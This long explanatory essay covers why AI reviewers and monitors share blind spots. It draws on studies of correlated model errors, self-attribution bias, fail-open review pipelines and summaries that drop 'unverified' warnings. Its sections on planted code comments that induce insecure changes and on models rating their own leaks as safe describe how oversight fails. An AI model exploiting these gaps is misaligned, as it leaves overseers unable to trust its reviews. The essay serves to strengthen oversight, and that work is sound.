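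The argument applies equally to an author and a reviewer, because the author may be more likely to make mistakes in the same places where the reviewer is more likely to miss them. Ghanem argues that this gets worse when one model, or two models with much the same training, fill both roles, because a model that tends to write a certain flaw will also tend to treat it as normal. Two organisations could therefore satisfy every kind of independence in the IEEE's standard and still miss the same errors because they license the same model.

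Covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller, whose theory Ghanem draws on, showed that deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, if the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI agents the original anti-missile specification. They tested 69 combinations of five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

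Most of the failing programs made the same mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from several companies. Smaller clusters of failures came from comparing angles at limited precision, much as in 1986, although this time the researchers attributed them to an ambiguity in the specification.

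Ron and colleagues also had the programs vote in every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they take as strong evidence that the method is useful. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for the other 47 would have been about 173. Voting is very good at suppressing the errors of a single bad program, but it did much less about the circle mistake. The worst trios still failed 419 times, which is also the number of cases, in each language taken separately, in which two or more programs failed together.

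*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a broader study using 224 programming problems and twelve models, supports the same conclusion. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, this percentage dropped below 30%. Changing the model helped far more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

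### How alike the errors of AI models are

These results concern writing programs rather than reviewing them, so they are only indirect evidence about AI reviewers. Several other studies compare models' judgements on the same questions.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

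Models can be expected to share more wrong answers than random choice would produce, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error. But neither point explains why some pairs of models agreed so much more than others. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a reviewer from another company may still miss the same errors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

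The 60% measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often they are wrong together, so it is not an error correlation in the sense of ρ. It is the more important number for some kinds of review, such as when a reviewer works out its own answer and compares it with the one under review. If both answers are wrong, the reviewer approves when it has made the same mistake and correctly rejects when it has made a different one, even though its own answer is also wrong.

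Kim and colleagues measured how this affects grading by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it often overrated models from its own company the most. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, since it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

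Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity to separate shared mistakes from shared competence. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement is a poor guide. Their measure takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce at those accuracies, and divides by the largest possible excess:

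similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Unrelated models score 0, and identical models that are fully confident score 1. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The calculation uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

They then had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the graded models' real accuracy. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Stopping models from grading their own work, as many leaderboards do to avoid self-preference, therefore removes only part of the bias.

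In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, and it should have been much greater if difficulty were the whole explanation. Difficulty therefore seems to explain only a little of the correlation here, although in theory it is enough to produce one. The study cannot identify the cause, and it covers multiple-choice tests taken by models that are now old.

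### Nine reviewers worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how many independent votes a panel of nine AI reviewers is equivalent to. The reviewers came from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. In the main task, they read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

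The average correlation between two reviewers' errors was 0.39, so the nine reviewers were worth 2.18 effective votes. Adding more reviewers with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The calculation above uses 0.39 as the correlation between missed errors, but only as an illustration, because the figure covers wrong labels of every kind. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, 0.60. Picking only the best model from each family lowered the effective votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

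If the reviewers' errors had been independent, the panel should have been right 94% of the time, but it was right only 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member alone (71.8%). On two further datasets, the best member beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Even when all nine reviewers agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items in the main task. With independent errors, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

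Nobody can know which panel member is best without a set of trusted answers. Someone who has to choose without them may still prefer a panel, because the panel did beat its average member, which was right 67.5% of the time. But the usual argument for panels, that many reviewers who agree are unlikely to all be wrong, is unsound.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Kohli tried weighting each reviewer by its accuracy, and also tried a statistical method that infers each reviewer's error rates from the pattern of votes. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. A third method, which weights reviewers by how their errors correlate, was less stable. It closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Asking the reviewers to reason step by step before answering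 made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli estimates that groups of people were worth 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 effective votes on the three sentence datasets, roughly twice as many as the models. The comparison is not fair, because two features of the estimate favour people.

The correct answer was defined as the one most people gave, so people could never all be wrong together. Kohli also drew ten labels per item from the pooled answers, which treats the annotators as interchangeable and hides any habits that particular people share.

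A more general weakness of the task is that many of its labels are contested. Kohli chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement among people, and on a contested item an "error" may only mean that the model sided with the minority. The models called sentence pairs contradictory more readily than people did, which accounts for about half of the wrong answers on items that all nine models got wrong. That could be a shared blind spot or a stricter reading of "contradictory".

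Two checks suggest that contested labels are not the main explanation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where the reviewer picks the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance, the panel was worth 1.99 votes. But none of this evidence comes from code review, and Kohli accepts that errors there may be either more alike or less alike.

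Newer models look no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench items. Each was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.41 independent votes. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, each of the others has about a 60% chance of being wrong too. The study also tested ten reviewers, made by giving each of five small open-weight models two different prompts. These ten were far less accurate, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.21, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent votes.

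Among the leading models, the correlation was about the same between companies (0.42) as between three versions of Gemini (0.40). It hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each item was for the small models, so the items that are difficult for leading models are not simply the ones that are difficult for weaker models.

Adding small models to a panel of leading ones can make its reviews more independent but less accurate. A leading model and a small one had a correlation of just 0.07, and a panel of six leading and five small models was worth 3.83 independent votes. But its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok, because much of the extra independence came from reviewers that are often wrong. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the leading models had a much smaller advantage, and the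 mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Mixing seems worthwhile when the added reviewers are nearly as good as the existing ones. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), for instance, one review by the author's own model and one by a different model together covered 56.7% of errors, while two reviews by the author's model covered 42.7%.

Ignoring the correlation can also make researchers too confident that one system is better than another. To show this, Hossain and colleagues treated ten reviewers' votes on 100 items as 1,000 separate observations. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than the other with this method but not when each item was counted once.

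### What a fixed-rule check adds

A test, parser or proof checker works differently from a model, so it need not miss the same errors. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors, and we can add either a second model that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.56 between the two models' misses, or a test that detects only half of all errors. Adding the second model leaves 6% of errors undetected, while adding the test leaves 5%, provided that the test is as likely to detect the errors the reviewer missed as any others. The test would be much less useful if it mostly detected errors that the reviewer catches anyway.

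In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) describe a system that decides whether a group of agents has really finished reconfiguring a computer network, based on a dossier of readings from the routers. They took six sound dossiers and made four faulty copies of each. One copy contained an outdated reading, one contained output from an undeclared command, one contained a reading that a later reading contradicted, and one presented a monitoring summary as raw output.

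Two AI reviewers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every dossier three times. They accepted all 30 every time, including the 24 that were faulty. The reviewers agreed with each other and with their own repeated assessments on every dossier, so their agreement did not help distinguish the faulty dossiers from the sound ones. A fixed-rule checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 faulty ones.

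The rules were written for exactly those four defects, though, while the models had to find them unprompted.

Zhang and colleagues set the rules before the experiment, and they do not present the checker as a general solution. The system's existing fixed-rule gate, which had no rules about these defects, also passed all 24. The models were small, and might have done better with a list of what to look for, as GPT-6 Astra did when Yang and colleagues gave it one. The fair conclusion is that once somebody can describe a defect precisely, a rule should check for it, and models should be used to look for other problems.

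Rules can also check things that a dossier's content does not reveal. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 27 dossiers whose readings looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, had replaced the genuine record, or predated a fault. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, while rules that compared each reading's source and time with the system's own records rejected them all.

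### Checkers with a proof behind them

The most rigorous fixed-rule checks come from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Much of it relies on solvers, programs that search for a solution to a logical formula. Anyone can check a solution that a solver reports, but if it reports that none exists, for example that there is no way to attack a system, there is nothing to check. That report could be wrong, because solvers have bugs.

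A certificate solves this problem. The solver writes down its argument as a list of small steps, each naming the earlier steps it follows from. A checker only has to confirm each step, without searching, so it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write such checkers and the proofs that they work. Most kinds of certificate have two separately written checkers. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers in the main trial, and the project uncovered serious defects in five solvers and three existing proof checkers.

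When software checks a proof, it does not matter whether the agents that wrote and reviewed it share blind spots, because a false proof fails at some step even if both believe it. No panel of AI reviewers offers a comparable guarantee. But the guarantee covers only what the specification states, and it depends on other components working, including compilers, some of the programs that read the input, and the core of the proof software. Philipp publishes a list of these components, which is good practice, and says that a wrong specification can be approved and then locked.

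This nearly happened in one part of the project, which needed a formal account of what a certain programming notation means. The automatic validator reported complete success in every round, yet four of the six independent reviews found flaws. In the fourth round, a reviewer produced a false proof that the system marked as validated and certified, because two of its components interpreted a specially made symbol differently. Reviewers using counterexamples did better than the rules here, the opposite of the result in the network experiment.

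Errors can also lie just outside the part that a proof covers. Philipp deliberately altered one checker to swap its two possible endings, so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. The altered version still passed formal verification because the proof covered the decision but not the line that reports it. Philipp has since extended the proof to that step, although the instructions that print the word still have to be taken on trust.

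### Tests by the author of the code

Few projects have machine-checked proofs, so for most software the fixed-rule check is a set of tests. A test gives the same result every time, but somebody has to decide what output counts as correct. If the author of the code decides, the test may contain the same mistake as the code.

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over £50, and a coding agent misreads this as £50 or more. Based on that misreading, it writes the code and a test that checks that an order of exactly £50 gets free delivery. The test passes, but running it again, even on another machine, doesn't provide an independent check.

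*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes a common practice in which a model writes a program and then writes tests for it, using the program as its main source of information. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) cites research in which models shown faulty code wrote far fewer tests that exposed the fault than models shown a correct version, partly because they assumed the faulty behaviour was intended. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is the usual measure of thoroughness, but when the tests came from faulty code, it was only weakly related to the number of bugs they found.

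Writing the tests from the specification rather than the code helps. According to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), giving the model a written description of the intended behaviour improved fault detection, but the tests were still unreliable, so people had to check the expected answers. In Philipp's project, the agents' own tests for one program missed 15 of 18 planted faults, three of which could have led the program to accept a false result. After an independent review, 101 additional tests caught all 18.

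A specification can be wrong or incomplete, and every check against it then has the same flaw. Ghanem points out that a test, a proof and a panel of models all compare the work with a stated requirement, and none of them can show whether that requirement is what people need. In the earlier example of a bug fix that fails for customers with no address on file, the specification might never mention such customers. The fix could then pass its tests and be proved to meet the specification, but still fail the first time one of those customers placed an order.

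## Keeping the reviewer's judgement separate from the work under review

Even two reviewers with different blind spots stop being independent once one knows what the other decided. Breast screening programmes can measure how much this matters by hiding the first reader's opinion from the second. From July 2009 to July 2011, the programme in the south of the Netherlands alternated monthly between blinded and non-blinded reading. Under both methods, it referred every woman on whom the two readers disagreed. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) compared 44,491 blinded screens with 42,996 non-blinded ones.

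| Outcome | Blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught | 83% | 76% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Women referred | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Women with a false alarm | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Precision | 22% | 23% |

The difference in cancers found could be due to chance, but the difference in the catch rate, which also accounts for cancers that surfaced between screenings, probably isn't. Klompenhouwer and colleagues estimate that, for every 1,000 women, blinding would find 0.9 more cancers and lead to 4.4 more referrals, or about four false alarms for each extra cancer. They recommend blinding on that basis.

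In English breast cancer screening, blinding the second reader was associated with fewer recalls. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covered 1,119,191 women at 43 centres, all of which sent disagreements to arbitration. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. An agreed recall usually skips arbitration, so a second reader who goes along with a doubtful recall removes the step that might have overturned it. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.16% of women with non-blinded reading and 3.96% with blinded reading. Precision was 20.6% without blinding and 22.1% with it, and the catch rate was between 82% and 83% in both cases.

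The English comparison is weaker evidence than the Dutch one, because most of the English centres used only one of the two methods. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, which suggests that the centres differed in other ways. But the six centres that used both methods showed much the same pattern.

The two studies also differ on which of the first reader's decisions influence the second. English second readers were more likely to recall a woman if they knew the first reader had recalled her, but when the first reader had passed her as normal, they recalled her about 2.3% of the time whether or not they knew. In the Dutch programme, one reader's flag was enough for a referral, so following a recall changed nothing. The extra cancers in the blinded months must therefore have come mostly from women whom the first reader had passed, unless the first readers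 also worked differently in those months. So Dutch second readers seem to have deferred to a "normal" verdict, while English ones did not, and it is unclear why.

Warnings from other staff can have a similar effect. Dutch radiographers can flag suspicious mammograms for the radiologists. *Added value of prereading screening mammograms for breast cancer* describes a study from 2017 to 2019 in which radiologists saw these warnings in alternate months. With the warnings hidden, they recalled 2.1% of women instead of 2.4% and found just as many cancers, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Prereading of screening mammograms by technologists may not improve interpretation*. The programme still used the hidden warnings. Every six weeks, staff reviewed the cases where radiologists and radiographers had disagreed, and could then recall women.

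Reviewers can become much less accurate when they see a wrong suggestion before making their own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

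### A false fingerprint match that four examiners accepted

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help identifying it. The FBI's computer picked 20 candidates from a database of millions, and an examiner concluded that one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. A second examiner, who knew of this conclusion, verified the match, and a unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and a court-appointed expert also agreed with the match. All four were wrong. Two weeks after the arrest, the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the court released Mayfield.

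The verifier knew the first verdict, and some members of an expert panel that the FBI convened called the verification "tainted" as a result. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) was more cautious, finding no compelling evidence that the FBI's procedure had stopped the verifier from objecting. The investigators had little evidence either way, since the verifier declined an interview and the FBI had not required any record of the verifier's reasoning. They also thought it significant that the court's expert, who had no colleague to offend, reached the same conclusion.

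The court expert's agreement with the FBI is weaker evidence than it looks. The expert faced no pressure from colleagues but presumably knew the FBI's answer, because the court had asked for a review of an identification the FBI had already made.

The investigators had better evidence of a bias that began before the verification. Ten details of the Madrid print resembled Mayfield's. After finding these, the examiners began to see further details that were not there in the unclear parts of the Madrid print, because Mayfield's print had led them to expect them. They also explained away differences. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not match, and they attributed it to a separate touch, possibly by another finger or person. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners record what they see in a crime-scene print before comparing it with a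 suspect's, and that the FBI adopt blind verification.

The FBI also had a chance to correct the error more than three weeks before the arrest. On 13 April, it learned that the Spanish police had compared the prints and found no match. Two days later, the FBI's examiners declared themselves "absolutely confident" without having found out why the Spanish disagreed. By then they knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. One of them admitted that the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically if the suspect had been someone else.

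### What blind verification would catch

After the Mayfield case, an FBI committee recommended research into how accurate fingerprint examiners are. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, many of them difficult. In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, the examiners declared six false matches, a rate of 0.1%. An average of 23 examiners looked at each pair, and no two made the same false match. A second examiner who didn't know the first one's conclusion would therefore very probably have disagreed with each of the six.

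Examiners wrongly ruled out a true match much more often, in 7.5% of comparisons, and 85% of them did so at least once. Some pairs misled many examiners, which makes a second examiner less helpful. Ulery and colleagues estimate that two examiners would both wrongly rule out the same matching pair 0.85% of the time, compared with 0.3% if their errors were unrelated. One examiner alone does this for 5.3% of matching pairs, when the total includes pairs where the examiner set the print aside as unusable. So a blinded second examiner would repeat about a sixth of these mistakes. In the other cases, the second examiner might only call the comparison inconclusive, but the laboratory would still know that the two disagreed.

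Nobody in this study checked anyone else's work, so it cannot show how many errors a verifier would have missed because they knew the first examiner's answer. Six false matches are also too few to show that two examiners rarely make the same one.

Ulery and colleagues point out that a verifier who receives only declared matches knows the first examiner's answer even if nobody mentions it. Professional guidelines required verification only for declared matches, so a laboratory has to mix in other kinds of conclusion to hide that answer. A coding agent that calls a reviewer only when it considers its fix finished reveals its verdict in the same way.

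Examiners also avoided many of their own mistakes when they saw the same prints a second time. In Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions and none of four false matches. Four is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a fresh look has some value even when the same person takes it.

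### The same work inside and outside the author's conversation

An AI model can review work afresh in a new conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes by having ten models judge work presented in three ways. In the neutral version, the work was part of the user's message in a new conversation. In the second, it appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own output, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates work as safer or more correct in the second or third version than in the neutral one.

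The experiments covered several kinds of work. In one, models fixed bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public software projects, and rated whether the fixes were correct. In another, the researchers planted comments in the code that told the model to write something insecure, kept only the cases where it did, and asked whether to approve the result. Other tasks involved scam emails, malware pop-ups, and agents that could leak confidential documents by email.

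In the neutral ratings of bug fixes, a random correct fix scored higher than a random faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the fix appeared as the model's earlier output, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. The models raised their ratings of faulty fixes more than those of correct ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. In one setting with planted comments, the bias made the models five times as likely to approve a compromised change.

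Some individual ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral version, but 0 when the leak was presented as the model's own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more before answering made no consistent difference.

Telling the models who had written the work hardly affected their ratings. In new conversations, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Removing the author's name from a prompt therefore probably offers little protection compared with moving the work to a new conversation.

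Ordinary testing would usually miss the problem, because developers tend to test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias mostly disappears on such examples, even if they appear in the conversation as the reviewer's own output. For the bug fixes, the model again ranked the correct fix first 99% of the time. The bias came back when the model judged work it had just written itself. A developer who used the fixed examples to set the minimum rating for approval would therefore let through more faulty fixes than the test predicted.

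Fixed examples sometimes reveal a bias. Ratings of the scam emails and pop-ups shifted, although none of the tested models had produced those actions. By contrast, on a fixed set of texts about ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models were on average stricter about text that was presented as their own.

The tasks were short and simple, so the bias could be larger or smaller after hours of real work. Its cause is also unknown. Khullar and colleagues think it very unlikely that the models were deliberately covering for themselves, though the effect on a safety check is similar either way.

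The bias is fairly easy to avoid. A helper agent that starts with a fresh context, the default in Anthropic's kit, judges the work from outside the author's conversation. A fork, which copies that conversation, looks much more like the biased versions, and so does asking an agent at the end of a job whether it is sure. Both are tempting because they are simple and reusing a conversation can use less computation than starting a new one.

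### How much of self-preference is favouritism

Researchers have also reported that when AI graders compare two answers, they favour their own, even in a fresh conversation. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues show that much of this may be a measurement error (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026). The usual test counts how often a grader votes for its own answer when that answer was the worse one. But these cases tend to involve questions the grader finds hard, so it might vote for a bad answer no matter who wrote it.

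Their correction replaces the grader's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, and asks the grader to choose again:

excess self-preference = P(votes for its own worse answer) − P(votes for another model's worse answer)

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%. It voted for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 43%, so only the difference of 19 percentage points counts as favouritism. After this correction, across 37,448 comparisons, only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, and on average 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. When GPT-4 compared news summaries, it was less likely to choose the worse summary if it had written that summary itself than if another model had.

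Some models still show real favouritism. On MMLU, the excess rose steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 model, from 3 points for the smallest to 19 for the largest. The study's models are now old, though, and for open-ended tasks Roytburg and colleagues relied on other AI models to decide which answer was worse.

This correction does not undermine the experiments on self-attribution bias, because those compared ratings of the same work, which was equally hard to judge each time. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's position in the conversation deserves more attention than the fact that it wrote the work. They also suggest that hiding the author's identity would prevent few of the wrong votes in the second study, because in most cases the grader could not tell that the answer was bad. Those cases call for a more capable reviewer or a fixed-rule check.

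### Who chooses what the reviewer sees

Even in a new conversation, a reviewer can judge only what it is given. *Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for theoretical physics calculations that handles this problem well in one respect and less well in another. A main agent breaks a problem into steps and records every assumption, derivation and computation in a permanent ledger. A separate verifier can then check a single entry, seeing only that entry and the earlier ones listed as its dependencies. It restates the claim in its own words, tries to derive the result by a different route, and tests special cases. If the verifier rejects the step, the main agent has to correct it and redo whatever relied on it.

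The verifier is well shielded from the main agent's reasoning elsewhere, but the main agent decides which steps it checks, and submits those it considers pivotal. This limits what even an excellent verifier can achieve:

overall catch rate = share of errors submitted × catch rate on submitted work

If the steps the main agent submits contain 30% of the errors and the verifier catches 90% of those, the overall catch rate is 27%. A perfect verifier would raise it only to 30%. The main agent may choose steps sensibly, since pivotal steps are often difficult, but errors in steps that looked routine will tend to go undetected.

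The main agent also lists the entries each step depends on. If a step relies on an assumption missing from the list, the verifier may notice that the listed entries do not support the claim, or it may make the same assumption without noticing.

Morgensztern and colleagues address much of this with a second review. Before the researcher receives an answer, another verifier reads the whole ledger and works back from the answer to the original problem. It looks for missing steps and unrecorded assumptions, and recomputes some key quantities with its own tools. A rejection blocks the release, and any later change to the solution requires a new review. Because this verifier reads the whole ledger, the main agent can no longer keep a recorded step from being reviewed by not submitting it. But the verifier also sees the main agent's entire argument and the earlier verdicts on individual steps, so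 it is less blinded than the first. Having the software pick some steps at random for the narrower check would help, because the main agent would have no say in the selection.

A summary written by the system under review creates both problems. If a coding agent tells the reviewer that it has fixed the address bug and that all tests pass, it has chosen what to mention and given its own verdict. The summary may also contain unsupported claims, as did many of the reports that Yang and colleagues checked.

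### Evidence first, explanation last

All this suggests an order of work for a reviewer: raw evidence first, a written verdict next, and the author's explanation last.

The reviewer should start in a new conversation with the user's original request, the complete set of changes and the logs. The surrounding software should supply these, so that the author cannot leave anything out, and the reviewer should be free to open other files. The reviewer writes down its verdict and reasons before it reads the author's explanation. It may then change its mind, but the first verdict stays on record next to the second, with the evidence that prompted the change. Without the first verdict, nobody could tell later whether the reviewer had found a problem and been talked out of it.

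The Spanish police worked in roughly this order in the Mayfield case, comparing the prints and reaching a negative result before an FBI examiner came to Madrid to explain the match. They agreed to look again in light of the explanation, and about four weeks later they identified the right man.

The main drawback is that a reviewer without the author's explanation may object to sound work. Suppose a coding agent deletes a check on customers' addresses because another part of the system now performs it. A reviewer without that information will reasonably flag the deletion. The screening studies suggest that the number of such false alarms depends on how flags are handled. Blinding produced more of them in the Dutch programme, which acted on every flag, but was associated with fewer in England, where an arbiter looked at disputed flags. Neither result shows how many extra objections an AI code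 reviewer would raise, so a developer would have to try both orders on the same changes and count the objections.

The reviewer can avoid some of these false alarms if it has the requirements, the project's conventions and its known constraints from the start, as long as they come from the user or the project's own files. Only the author's conclusions and its arguments for them need to wait. Once the reviewer has those, it can resolve many objections with little work. In the example, the coding agent names the file that now contains the address check, and the reviewer opens it, confirms that the check works and withdraws its objection. If the agent only insists that the deletion is safe, the reviewer should keep its verdict because it has learned nothing new.

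## Verdicts that are cut short, softened or lost on the way

An error can get through even when a reviewer reaches the right verdict, if that verdict never gets to whoever decides. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), one model attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and a second, gpt-oss-20b, accepted or rejected each solution. The company hosting the second model limited it to 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) a minute. On 29% of the problems, the review ran into this limit and came back as empty text. The software treated any review it could not read as an acceptance, so all of these solutions passed.

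Tanveer reports no accuracy for that run, but an illustration shows how much such a fault can matter. If lost verdicts count as approval, and the losses are random, then:

catch rate of the whole check = reviewer's catch rate × share of verdicts that arrive

A reviewer that would catch 56% of errors then catches 0.56 × 0.71, or about 40%. False alarms fall in the same proportion, so a developer who notices only how often the check delays good work might think it had improved. The 40% figure assumes that verdicts are lost at random, which is generous because long solutions use up more of the allowance and are probably more likely to contain a mistake.

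Tanveer noticed the fault because the software also flagged each unreadable review. The host's limit was fixed, so the reviewer now received only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, with a marker showing that earlier steps were missing. More verdicts arrived, but the reviewer could not check the steps that had been cut. In the final run, 16% of the reviews still went missing and again counted as acceptances.

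The 56% comes from that final run, in which the reviewer rejected 27 of the 48 wrong solutions. This figure is right for the whole set-up, but it understates the reviewer's ability. If the lost reviews fell evenly on right and wrong solutions, the reviewer caught about 67% of the wrong solutions it reported on. If they all fell on wrong solutions, it caught 84%. Someone who saw only the 56% might replace the model instead of fixing the connection.

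Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker reviewer, returned mostly empty text when it got the full-length input. With the shorter input, it wrote fluent reviews that accepted almost everything. If the software fails open, treating a missing verdict as an acceptance, both behaviors produce nearly the same results, and the only way to distinguish them is to count the missing verdicts.

### How a summary removes a warning

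An empty review at least leaves a gap that software can detect. If a summary drops a warning, the text that arrives looks complete.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested AI reviewers that approve or refuse an agent's actions. Each of the 40 test actions, such as giving a contractor access to an internal dashboard, was acceptable with real authorization but risky without it. The reviewer received a note about the authorization. In one version, the note was labeled "UNVERIFIED" and said that the claim of authorization came from a planning agent. In another, it said only that the action was authorized.

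Removing the label and the attribution raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All eleven reviewers approved the bare claim about as often as a claim marked "VERIFIED". A few, including Mistral-7B, approved nearly everything even with the warning in place, so removing it could barely raise their approval rates.

Hu then measured how often ordinary handoffs remove such a warning. Five models summarised notes that contained it, and two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, independently judged 60 of the summaries. One judge found that 10% had lost the "unverified" status, and the other found 13%. Nearly all of those summaries came from the smallest of the five models, and three of the models never dropped the status.

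Memory compression, in which an agent shortens its notes before storing them, lost the status much more often. Across 250 stored notes from five models, the share that lost it ranged from 36% to 90%, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B had the 90% rate, although it had not lost the status in any of its 12 summaries. So a model that summarises faithfully may still be a poor choice for writing memory notes.

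When a pipeline of a summariser, a memory step and a reviewer shortened the original note, three different reviewers approved between 57% and 81% of the risky actions. With the full note, they approved 5% or fewer, but they also refused between 47% and 100% of a set of harmless requests. They refused none of those harmless requests after the note was shortened. The warning in the full note made these reviewers more cautious about everything rather than better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. All three were small models, and larger ones may be better at telling them apart.

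Even when a more faithful summariser kept some wording about verification in 98% of the notes, two reviewers still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries tended to state the authorization as the main point and leave the caveat for the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." Hu also added a warning to the end of notes that had lost theirs. Approval of the 15 actions concerned fell by 15 to 27 percentage points but stayed between 41% and 69%.

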